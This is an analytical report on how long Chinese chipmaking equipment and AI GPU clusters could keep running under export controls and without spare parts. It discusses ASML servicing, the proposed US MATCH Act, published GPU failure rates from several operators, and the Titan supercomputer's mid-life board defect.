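Yangtze Memory stayed in the market after the cutoff. In October 2023, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found a Yangtze Memory chip with 232 layers of storage cells and described it as the most advanced on the market. Yangtze Memory had designed its first 232-layer chip before the cutoff, so this is mainly evidence that the plant could still produce chips. A chip with about 270 layers, which TechInsights examined in early 2025, is better evidence that the company could also develop new processes.

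Several things besides the skill of Yangtze Memory's engineers could explain this. The company had stocks of parts and large sums of state money. Flash memory gains capacity by stacking layers, which depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography, and Chinese toolmakers are strongest in those two fields. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service their machines. Some American parts probably arrived through intermediaries, as they did at Russian airlines. Public sources don't give the plant's yield, so it may have succeeded while spoiling a lot of wafers.

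Yangtze Memory is still the better guide to what would happen at a working plant. It was an experienced owner, and after losing some of its suppliers it kept going for years and even improved its product. But ASML did not leave, so we don't know how the plant would have done without ASML as well.

### Forecasts for ASML's machines

The best-known forecast, from a Bloomberg report of August 2024, is that some of ASML's machines in China might stop working as early as 2025 if the company could no longer service them or supply parts. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Dutch government would probably not renew some of ASML's licences to do so when the licences expired at the end of 2024.

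The expected cutoff did not happen. ASML was still servicing machines in China in October 2026, when IO+ reported that the proposed American law would end that servicing. The forecast therefore remains untested, and the machines' continued operation is not evidence against it.

Later forecasts vary widely. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China's advanced plants would stop working within a year, but it considers it more likely that the plants would keep running. According to IO+, some critics of the bill think a freeze on maintenance might not stop China's progress at all.

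None of these forecasts comes with a published failure rate for unserviced machines. ASML has long said that about 95 percent of the lithography systems it sold over three decades are still in use. This is good evidence that the frames, lenses and stages can last for decades, but ASML supplied parts and engineers for those machines, so the figure is weak evidence of how long they would last without that support.

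The one-year forecast is plausible under complete denial because the laser's chambers wear out. If a chamber lasts a year in constant use, the chambers in a large fleet will on average be half worn when the cutoff begins. The owner then has enough chamber life left for about six months of full operation, and cannibalizing machines can't add to it. Running half the machines would extend operation to a year, at half the output.

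But another company might be able to supply the laser. ASML buys its light sources from specialists, chiefly its subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese replacement. A forecast that the machines will stop "within a year" therefore depends mostly on how good RSLaser's lasers are. The first machines could stop within months unless RSLaser can make enough chambers that work in them, in which case the limit shifts to parts that wear out over several years.

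### How many machines China has

IO+ puts the number of DUV machines in Chinese plants at more than 300, but does not give an original source. In November 2023 Shen Bo, ASML's president in China, told Chinese media that the company would have nearly 1,400 lithography and measurement machines in the country by the end of the year. That total includes older lithography machines that don't use immersion, and machines in foreign-owned plants.

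Spending provides a rough check on the figure of 300 machines. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. An immersion machine costs roughly $60 million to $80 million, so the money would have bought about 160 to 220 of them if it had all gone on that type. With earlier purchases included, 300 is a believable number for immersion machines but far too low for all the ASML equipment in China.

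The same article gives ASML's service revenue in China as $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Across 1,400 machines, that is $0.7 million to $1.1 million each, close to the $1.4 million per aircraft that Russian airlines' imports of parts appear to cost. The comparison is loose because ASML's revenue covers engineers and upgrades as well as parts, but it suggests that smugglers would have to move goods on a similar scale to replace ASML's support, with far fewer sellers to buy from.

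### The rules now in force

US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, ChinaTalk reports. The rules also apply to American citizens who work for foreign companies, and in October 2022 ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

The Netherlands instead requires export licences. ASML has needed one for its newer immersion machines since September 2023, and the Dutch government extended its own licensing to two older models a year later. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines already in China, including models they can no longer sell there. Dutch engineers can therefore continue to work at a plant that makes chips for Huawei after American engineers have had to leave.

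### What the MATCH Act would change

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would close this gap. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it on 2 April with cosponsors from both parties. If allied governments did not adopt matching controls in time, the bill would require American officials to apply American law to those countries' companies. A companion bill in the Senate also calls for denying servicing licences, according to U.S. Congress records.

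Sponsors have since softened the House text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), written for the committee meeting of 22 April, gave allies more time and removed the instruction to deny every servicing licence. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding similar wording to the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

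| | As introduced in April | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at listed plants | licence required, policy of denial | licence required |
| Selling equipment and parts to listed plants | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Duration | five years | five years |

Both versions cover Chinese plants that make advanced chips. They also cover the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Yangtze Memory, although the June text includes them only where American controls already applied in January 2026. The April text also names Huawei and Hua Hong, another chipmaker, and covers companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with any listed company. The June text leaves this out. Both exempt plants that foreign companies already own in China.

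The definition of servicing is very broad. It covers installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, "whether in-person or remote", so an ASML engineer would need a licence to give advice over the telephone.

Parts come under a separate rule that limits exports to the listed plants. The rule covers foreign products that contain any controlled American content or a chip that American technology probably helped to make. ChinaTalk thinks the wording leaves open whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers. The June text makes such deliveries less likely, because it gives deep ultraviolet light sources as an example of a component that officials should consider controlling. Officials would still have to decide how strictly to enforce the rule, and ChinaTalk expects them to do the minimum.

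It is also unclear how strict the softened servicing rule would be. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that applications for servicing licences would no longer face a policy of denial. But the June text also requires officials to certify every year that they review those applications "under the same standard", right after a clause about presuming denial for exports. An administration could read this as permission to refuse nearly every application if it wanted to end servicing, or it could grant licences freely if it wanted a deal with Beijing.

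The period for negotiation also gives Chinese plants time to prepare. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 with the June deadline, the controls on allied companies would begin in late August, or in late October with the extension. At the 2025 rate, Chinese companies could import about 60 more DUV machines in the first 240 days, and they would probably try to buy faster. Both texts acknowledge the risk of stockpiling, but require officials to report on steps against it only if they extend the deadline.

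### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version of the MATCH Act. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reproduced a news report that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the measure. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so attaching the Act would greatly improve its chances of becoming law. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of China chip bills, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

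IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the proposal too broad and thinks it may miss this year's deadline and have to wait until next year. He does expect enough support in Congress for further limits of some kind.

### The arguments for and against

The sponsors' first argument is about security. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without these tools China can't make its own chips and probably won't be able to "for years to come". Their second argument is about fairness to American companies, which lost their servicing business in China while foreign competitors kept theirs. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office, explains that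 the Commerce Department would act alone only after the deadline for allies had passed.

Mast's claim is too strong. China already makes large numbers of less advanced chips, and Yangtze Memory kept producing after its American engineers left. The claim is more reasonable for advanced processors, which depend on ASML's immersion machines.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US MATCH Act applying American law to Dutch companies. It formally rejected the bill in November because it threatened Dutch sovereignty and ASML's business (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also thinks the bill would harm European industry (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). In Paris on 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch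 Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+ reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk.

Beijing objects to what it calls long-arm jurisdiction. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) argues that Washington would dictate policy to sovereign states and alienate its own allies. Beijing also warned in July that the American proposals threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). IO+ reports that under decrees China adopted this year, foreign companies risk severe punishment if they drop a contract to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore face punishment in one country or the other whether it leaves China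 or stays.

Most of this dispute is about who may decide, which doesn't affect how long the machines would last. ChinaTalk raises a more relevant objection, that the bill could speed up China's use of its own tools. It probably would, since a plant with no access to ASML would have to buy Chinese parts even if they were worse. But China was already spending heavily on its own machines while ASML's engineers were still in Chinese plants, so only some of that effort would be new.

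### What China could use instead

**Stockpiled parts** are the most certain substitute but also the most limited. Chinese chipmakers have had warning since 2018 and could have bought several years' supply of laser chambers, wafer tables and sensors, but no public figures show whether they did. A stockpile protects well against predictable wear. However, as the calculations for spares showed, an owner who needs many kinds of part should expect to run out of one of them early.

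If foreign toolmakers left China, chip plants there could find former supplier staff more easily than Iran could in 1979. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers locally, and the industry also uses subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. These people would stay, and chip plants could offer them more money. They know how to replace and adjust modules on site, but ASML may send people from the Netherlands for some specialised repairs. Local engineers would also lose access to ASML's diagnostic data and to the designers who solve unfamiliar faults.

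Experienced engineers can also help build new machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, using some components from older ASML machines. The prototype had produced EUV light but no working chips.

**Third-party service firms** already work on ASML's machines. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese plants had upgraded older immersion machines with second-hand stages, lenses and sensors. If outside engineers can fit a better wafer stage, they can presumably replace a broken one. According to ChinaTalk, unauthorised copies of parts are also common in the industry because designs leak. Second-hand parts get around supply restrictions, as do the parts that keep Russian airliners flying. They are scarcer than aircraft parts, though, because the world has far fewer immersion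 machines than Boeings, and plants elsewhere still use most of those machines.

Chinese-made components and machines are improving but scarce. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) describes a state-backed programme, led by Shanghai Aishengna, that aims to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025.

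By a rough estimate using the equation for Iran's fighters, 20 Chinese machines a year would replace the losses of a fleet of 300 if about 7 percent of it failed each year. At a loss rate of 20 percent, the fleet would shrink towards 100 machines. This assumes that a Chinese machine is as good as the one it replaces, which is unlikely at first, but a plant could use Chinese machines for coarse layers and keep ASML's for the critical ones. The MATCH Act would make the programme harder by also cutting off Chinese toolmakers from foreign components.

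With these substitutes, a general halt within a year is unlikely unless the laser supply fails. A decline over several years seems more likely. Yields and operating hours would fall first, and the most advanced chips would be affected most. Plants that make older chips could keep running much longer because they can tolerate larger errors.

### Making replacement AI chips

Falling output from Chinese plants would affect an AI cluster only by reducing the supply of new processors. The 8,000-GPU cluster from the earlier example loses about 400 GPUs a year. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if its output had fallen 90 percent from that level, to 20,000 chips, replacing the cluster's lost GPUs would have taken 2 percent of it.

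Replacing failed processors across the whole country would take more chips. If China had a million AI processors and 5 percent failed each year, it would need 50,000 replacements annually. If production started at 200,000 a year and fell by 20 percent annually, it would stay above 50,000 for about six years. During that time China could still replace its losses, but it would have fewer chips left each year for new clusters.

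AI chips are not interchangeable, although both calculations treat them as if they were. A Huawei Ascend processor does not fit into an Nvidia server and runs different software, so an owner would have to add complete Huawei nodes and would find it hard to use them with the Nvidia ones on a single training job. Huawei's processors also need advanced memory chips, so a shortage of those could stop production while the lithography machines still worked. An owner cut off from Nvidia has to keep its original cluster running with the GPUs it already has, apart from what independent workshops can repair.

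## How often GPUs fail in clusters that are being repaired

Without spare parts, an AI cluster shrinks at a rate that depends mainly on how many of its GPUs fail permanently each year. Operators have published a lot about failures, but nearly all their figures are counts of interruptions, only some of which require a new part. No operator of a large AI cluster seems to have published the share of its GPUs that it had to replace in a year, which would be more useful.

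### Restarts and replacements

Hardware that stops a job often works again straight away. A brief network outage can leave a job hung even after the connection returns, and a GPU memory error can crash a program but leave the GPU able to run the next one. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the program was enough to recover from 73 percent of failures.

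ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found a smaller share in its largest jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs. Retrying on the same machines fixed 23 percent of failures, and undoing a recent code change fixed another 9 percent. ByteDance's software took a machine out of the job in 33 percent of cases.

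A machine removed from a job may be healthy, because ByteDance would rather lose a few good machines temporarily than keep thousands of GPUs waiting for an exact diagnosis. In one case, its software removed six machines from a stalled job, and several days of testing showed that only two of them had defective GPUs.

Error messages are also a poor guide to how often GPUs fail. ByteDance recorded about 55,000 incidents in three months across all its training jobs. Nearly 20,000 were "CUDA errors", a general error reported by Nvidia's software that can come from a bad chip or bad code. It recorded only 76 incidents as unavailable GPUs and 188 as GPU memory errors. Engineers traced 62 illegal memory accesses in large jobs and found that mistakes in users' code caused 41 of them.

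### Meta's Llama 3 run

The best-known failure count comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which the company described in 2024. The run used up to 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unplanned interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, 54 to software bugs, and 35 to network switches and cables.

Annual rates follow from dividing these counts by the total running time:

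16,384 GPUs × 54/365 years = about 2,424 GPU-years

148 / 2,424 = 6.1 percent a year (faulty GPUs)

(148 + 72) / 2,424 = 9.1 percent a year (faulty GPUs and memory)

Counting all 419 interruptions gives a rate of 17 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses this broadest count and describes it as one GPU failure every 50,000 hours, or about six years. That figure is reasonable for working out how often a job must save its progress, which is its purpose there, but it would be misleading as a GPU lifetime because the 419 include interruptions caused by software bugs and bad cables.

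The 6 and 9 percent figures are not measured rates of permanent failure either, because Meta's count doesn't separate GPUs that returned to service after a reset from those that engineers replaced. If half of the 148 returned to service, the rate of permanent failure from that cause would be 3 percent. The count may also include the same GPU more than once, since a bad GPU can stop a job several times before anyone removes it.

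Counting interruptions can also understate failures, because a GPU that failed a check between jobs or died in an idle spare server would not have interrupted the run. In addition, 54 days is too short to show ageing. Epoch AI thinks Meta's GPUs were already past the early period in which defective units fail. If so, the rate might hold for a while, but the data don't show how often the GPUs would fail in their fifth year.

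The first two problems seem larger than the third, since a restart or reset fixes so many faults. Nine percent is therefore better treated as a high estimate than a typical one. It is right to include memory faults in the figure, because an H100's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor. A technician can't replace it like an ordinary memory module, so the owner can lose the whole GPU to a permanent memory fault.

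### Two research clusters at Meta

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) uses 11 months of records from two other Meta clusters, which together had about 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. The failure rate covers only jobs on more than 128 GPUs. A job counted as failed if a server stopped responding, or if the job crashed at about the time an automatic check found a serious fault.

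The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.3. With eight GPUs per server, that is 30 and 11 failures per 100 GPUs per year. The larger cluster's rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within the year, and permanent breakage alone would be unlikely to vary that much. In late 2023 a driver bug caused most of the failures until engineers fixed it. In the summer of 2024 a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up again. New checks also raised the rate by revealing faults that nobody had been looking for.

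Kokolis and colleagues report GPU replacements only as a ratio. The larger cluster's GPUs needed replacing about three times as often as the smaller one's, close to the ratio between their failure rates. The researchers suggest that heavier workloads may explain both differences. If so, the owner of a sanctioned cluster could make its GPUs last longer by running lighter workloads, much as Iran preserved its F-14s by flying them less.

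### The University of Illinois study

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted errors instead of failed jobs. They analysed 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Most were A100s and A40s (a cheaper model of the same generation), and 320 were H100s. If a GPU repeated an error message within five seconds, they counted it once.

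The 848 older GPUs still produced 63,253 errors, or about 32 per GPU per year. If every error had permanently disabled a GPU, the average GPU would have lasted about 11 days.

| Error | Count | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error that the GPU failed to contain | 38,905 | reset, or work by an engineer |
| Invalid use of memory | 18,876 | often a fix to the program or driver |
| Fault in a link between GPUs | 2,987 | reset, or work by an engineer |
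| GPU's control processor not responding | 2,136 | reset or reboot |
| Two wrong bits in one block of memory | 32 | switch to a spare row of memory |
| Server can't reach the GPU | 31 | reset, or work by an engineer |

Only four GPUs had uncontained memory errors, and one of them produced 99 percent of these errors. Six GPUs had double-bit errors, mostly while the university was still testing the machine, and the operators probably replaced them. If all ten of these GPUs were beyond repair, and the 31 cases of an unreachable GPU were 31 more permanent failures, the loss would be about 2 percent a year. This estimate is rough because some of those GPUs surely recovered, and other GPUs may have failed permanently from faults in their links or control processors.

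The repair times also suggest that replacements were rare. An affected server returned to service after 0.3 hours on average, which is long enough for a reboot but not for finding, fitting and testing a new GPU.

Cui and colleagues also simulated an 800-GPU job and estimated that large jobs need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than they use. With a 1 percent hourly chance of a GPU failure, the job needed 160 extra GPUs if each recovery took 40 minutes, but only 40 extra GPUs if each took 5 minutes. The extra GPUs fill in for others that are restarting and will soon be back, so the 20 percent is not the share of GPUs that fail permanently.

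There are few results for H100s. Delta's 320 H100s had 112 errors in their first months, when few people were using them. Five of those errors were failed attempts to switch to a spare row of memory, which Cui and colleagues found unusual for such new GPUs. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as common on H100s as on A100s, perhaps because those H100s had more than twice as much memory.

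### IBM's server crashes

IBM's count is closer to a count of permanent failures. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes two years of work with Vela, a cluster of A100 servers. Clear hardware failures crashed about 2 percent of the servers each month on average, and 5 percent in the worst case. Later writers have turned these figures into a range, as in *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which puts the share of servers with hardware failures at 2 to 5 percent a month. The 2 percent average is the better figure for calculating an annual total.

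A leading cause of the crashes was failure of the board that holds a server's eight GPUs. Two percent a month is 24 percent of servers a year. If one failed GPU caused each crash, that would be 3 percent of GPUs a year. IBM says some crashes came from memory modules or other parts, which would lower the figure. But IBM counted GPU failures that left the server running separately, and including those would raise it.

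A fault in the shared board itself is worse for an owner without spares, because all eight GPUs are out of use until someone repairs the board or moves them to another one.

### A 504-GPU cluster in 2025

The most detailed record for newer hardware is Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup, a South Korean company that makes cluster-management software, helped run 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs, the generation after the H100. The cluster had 17 failure events during 55 days of monitoring in late 2025. On closer inspection, these events included 21 separate failures, of which 13 were in GPU hardware, four were slowdowns and four had no known cause.

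Thirteen GPU hardware failures in 55 days correspond to an annual failure rate of 17 percent per GPU. Many were clearly temporary. One server failed on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November, so it must have been working again in between.

Lablup describes one GPU replacement in detail. Over about 55 days, the GPU that was later replaced swapped 254 failing rows of memory for spare ones, slowly at first and then much faster. It reported no serious error, but in November its server could no longer detect it. One replacement in 76 GPU-years is a rate of 1.3 percent a year, but with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 7 percent. There may also have been other replacements.

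Although nothing broke, the slowdowns led operators to keep suspect servers out of the main job and give them small tasks instead. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

Converted to the same unit, the published rates differ enormously because they count different things:

| Source | Hardware | What counted as a failure | Per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | any unplanned interruption | 17% |
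| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 16,000 A100s | job lost to a hardware or system fault | 30% |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 8,000 A100s | the same | 11% |
| Cui and colleagues | 848 A100s and A40s | error in the log | about 3,200% |
| IBM | A100 servers | server crash from a hardware fault | 3% |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | GPU hardware failure | 17% |

### Cables, switches, power supplies and memory

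The evidence on the parts around the GPUs is thinner.

Network links appear to be quite durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between a network card and its switch fail each month, or about 0.7 percent a year. Switches there have crashes and critical errors at a rate of 0.051 percent a month, or about 0.6 percent a year. In the earlier example of a 100,000-GPU cluster, a link ran five years on average before failing, which is about thirty times Alibaba's link failure rate. Meta's Llama 3 run had 42 interruptions from network cards, switches and cables, or 1.7 percent per GPU per year. The figures for the 100,000-GPU cluster and the Llama 3 run probably include faults that cleared without a new part.

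Other server hardware interrupted the same run 14 times. Power supplies and solid-state drives caused three interruptions each, while CPUs, system memory, chassis and expansion boards caused two each. The run used about 2,048 servers, so the rate was close to 5 interruptions per 100 servers per year.

Counts like this can miss failed power supplies, because a server usually has more than one. At IBM, a server with a faulty power component kept running but cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150. A job on 768 GPUs ran almost three times slower until engineers found the cause.

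Many of the persistent faults in Meta's research clusters seem to lie outside the GPU. Kokolis and colleagues looked for servers that kept failing after normal checks and repairs, and found 40. They traced 28 percent of the faults to GPUs, 21 percent to memory modules, 15 percent to the connections between components inside the server, 8 percent to network cards and 5 percent to power supplies. An owner under sanctions would probably find memory modules and power supplies easier to replace than GPUs.

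Cooling appears in the records only indirectly. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that hardware accounted for 41 percent of maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, software for 46 percent, and the building or its environment for 13 percent. There seem to be no public failure rates for pumps in liquid-cooled AI clusters.

Those pumps matter more in Nvidia's rack-scale systems, which connect as many as 72 GPUs through shared switches and cool them with liquid. Kokolis and colleagues expected such systems to make the rack, instead of the server, the unit of repair. Public data on these systems is scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes failures in devices, servers and whole racks. It attributes most faults in the links between GPUs to the switch chips that connect them, and most of one group of server failures to power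 faults.

Link faults were also the most common kind in Lablup's cluster, accounting for six of the ten cases that error codes identified. The numbers are small, but the links between GPUs may be a weak point of recent designs. A bad switch affects eight GPUs in an ordinary server and could affect 72 in a rack.

The Beam report also says that 89 of 99 recorded failures in one deployment were resolved automatically. "Resolved" here refers to the computing job, which software can restart on healthy servers even if the failed hardware does not recover.

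### How often the maker had to help

No operator gives the share of failures that ended with a part going back to its maker, though IBM comes closest. When a GPU board or the links between GPUs failed badly enough to crash a server, the vendor usually fixed or replaced the system. Servers with failed memory modules returned sooner because IBM's own staff could replace the modules. The most frequent problem was a slow connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, and a reset fixed at least 95 percent of those cases.

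The most common faults at IBM needed no spare parts, but the vendor usually had to help with the worst ones. Kokolis and colleagues make a similar distinction, and their example of a permanent fault is degraded hardware that a vendor must repair or replace.

Operators also decide when a GPU is too unreliable to keep. ByteDance has a ticket category for GPUs whose uncorrected errors exceed a limit set by the company. An owner who couldn't get replacements would sensibly set a higher limit and accept more restarts, or move doubtful GPUs to smaller jobs. That owner would therefore keep using some of the GPUs that a well-supplied company retires.

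However, the operators in these studies had help that a sanctioned owner would lack. Nvidia was one of the five organisations that ran the B200 cluster. When nobody renewed that cluster's GPU licences after a hardware replacement, servers could not rejoin it and automatic restarts failed for hours. If a vendor had refused to renew the licences, working servers could have stayed out of use.

Spare capacity also depends on repairs. IBM kept about 10 percent of its servers in reserve and refilled the reserve with new or repaired ones. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs would need only 480 spare servers, less than half a percent of its total, if replacing a failed one took a day. A reserve of that size would run out in a day if it were not refilled.

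### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

The much-repeated claim that GPUs in data centres last only one to three years goes back to a second-hand remark that Google disputes. In October 2024, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported a social media post by an investment account. According to the post, an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, thought a GPU in use 60 to 70 percent of the time would last one or two years, or three at most. Google later told the site that the comments were inaccurate and did not match its experience.

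The anonymous remark could be right, but it came without data and doesn't fit the data available. The same article gives a 9 percent annual failure rate, calculated from Meta's Llama 3 training run. At that rate, which is probably too high, 76 percent of GPUs would still work after three years.

Meta reported 220 interruptions from GPUs and their memory during the 54-day run, including those that a reset fixed. If its GPUs had failed at a constant rate with an average life of three years, about 800 would have died in that time. With an average life of two years, about 1,200 would have.

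The claim could still be true if GPUs ran well at first and then wore out quickly in their second or third year. Old A100s are evidence against this. In November 2025 the head of CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, told CNBC that all its A100s were booked. Nvidia's finance chief said the same month that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Both companies gain if investors believe that GPUs last, and neither said how many A100s had failed. But customers could not have booked them if nearly all had failed within three years.

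The architect may have been describing interrupted jobs rather than broken GPUs. Meta's larger research cluster had 0.3 hardware or system failures per GPU-year, so a GPU would run for a little over three years on average between failures that stopped a job. Someone who sees such failures every day could easily mistake that interval for a GPU's lifetime.

Obsolescence may also contribute to the confusion. The Princeton analysis and the accounting dispute described earlier both concern when a newer chip makes an old one uneconomic, not when the old one breaks. Michael Burry estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by overestimating the useful life of their equipment. When Amazon shortened its estimate of useful life for some servers, it cited the faster pace of technology, especially in AI.

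### Annual rates of permanent failure

The rates below are judgements, because none of the records gives the number directly. For GPUs, a central estimate of 3 percent a year matches the rate of server crashes at IBM, and also the Llama 3 run if half of its 148 faulty GPUs needed replacing. The indirect evidence from Delta and the single replacement at Lablup suggest a lower rate, around 1 to 2 percent. The 5 percent in the earlier example cluster falls between the central and high estimates.

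All these rates come from hardware in its first few years, in clusters with working cooling and up-to-date software. They don't account for wear in later years. Titan, an older supercomputer that ran for about seven years, is a better guide to that. The rates also don't account for a defect shared by many GPUs of one model, which could push that model's failure rate far above the high estimate.

| Part | Low | Central | High | Reasons |
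|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, including its memory | 1% | 3% | 9% | Low: close to Lablup's one described replacement. Central: IBM's crashes, or half of Meta's faulty GPUs. High: every GPU and memory interruption in the Llama 3 run killed a GPU. |
| Network card and link, per GPU | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.7% | Low: about half of Alibaba's link failures needed a part. Central: all of them did. High: so did every network interruption in the Llama 3 run. |
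| Other server parts, per server | 2% | 5% | 12% | Low: under half of Meta's 14 interruptions from these parts needed a replacement. Central: all of them did. High: these parts caused half of IBM's crashes. |

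## Titan and Cheyenne, two large computers that could not be fully repaired

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran 18,688 GPUs for almost seven years, much longer than the failure records of newer clusters cover. Large numbers of the GPUs began to fail about halfway through, when Nvidia no longer made the model. Cheyenne, a supercomputer without GPUs at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), ran for two years longer than planned, and its operators stopped repairing broken nodes at the end. The histories of these two machines are the closest public records of large clusters running short of parts or repairs, although neither machine was under sanctions and both operators could still call the makers for help.

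### Titan's early years

Titan became the world's fastest computer in late 2012. Each node had one Nvidia K20X GPU and one ordinary processor.

Titan needed a repair by its maker, Cray, before it entered full service. Oak Ridge wanted 95 percent of the work in a 14-day test to finish successfully, but only 92 to 93 percent did. Engineers took several months to trace the fault to solder on Cray's main boards, according to Hruska's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. The solder contained too much gold, which made it brittle, and Cray had to repair the damaged cabinets.

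The GPUs then did better than expected. Projections had put GPU failures at one a day, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer* reports that logs from June 2013 to February 2015 showed a double-bit error, a memory error that the GPU can detect but not correct, about once every 160 hours. If every double-bit error had destroyed a GPU, Titan would have lost about 0.3 percent of its GPUs a year. At that rate, 98 percent would still have worked after seven years.

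Tiwari and colleagues attribute the good years partly to tough tests before Oak Ridge accepted the machine. Oak Ridge also moved suspect cards to a separate cluster for more testing and sent those that kept failing back to the vendor, so even the good years depended partly on the vendor taking back bad cards.

### A defect on the circuit board

GPU failures began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit errors ended 58 jobs in 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. Healthy GPUs also have an occasional double-bit error, so Oak Ridge removed a GPU only after it had several, and a failing GPU could end several jobs before it was removed. Heavy losses in April 2016 made the scale of the problem clear. At the peak, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day.

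By late 2016, more than a year after the rise began, Oak Ridge, Cray and Nvidia had traced it to a manufacturing defect on the card that held the GPU. The chip itself was sound. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the board had the wrong type of resistor, without protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on the resistor until it broke the circuit.

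This failure was permanent, and it could happen to an idle GPU as long as current reached the resistor, so a lighter workload would have helped Titan's GPUs only to the extent that it kept them cooler.

### Where the replacements came from

Nvidia no longer made the K20X, and had not allowed for a defect like this when it forecast how many spares customers would need. Oak Ridge had replaced about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017 and 9,500 by July, about half the GPUs in the machine. According to Zimmer and colleagues, reaching that total took a search for existing GPUs and some new manufacturing, but they do not say how many came from each source.

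Oak Ridge did not have enough replacement GPUs for every node, so it had to choose which ones to replace. Nvidia supplied a model that used each GPU's age, past failures and position in the room to predict whether it would fail. At the peak, the model was more than 90 percent accurate. In December 2016 Oak Ridge changed its service agreement with Cray so that technicians could replace GPUs before they failed. Failures dropped within a month, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *High Performance Computing Facility 2016 Operational Assessment* (2017).

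### The peak as an annual rate

Twelve nodes a day is 4,380 a year, or about 23 percent of Titan's GPUs. At that rate, with no replacements, Titan would have fallen below 80 percent of its GPUs working in a little under a year.

The failure rate of 12 nodes a day might not have lasted. Titan's records contain 4,220 failures among its older GPUs over the machine's whole life, less than a year's worth at that rate. Heat sped up the failures, so the GPUs in the hottest positions tended to fail first, leaving those likely to last longer. Some of the 12 nodes a day may also have had faults unrelated to the resistor.

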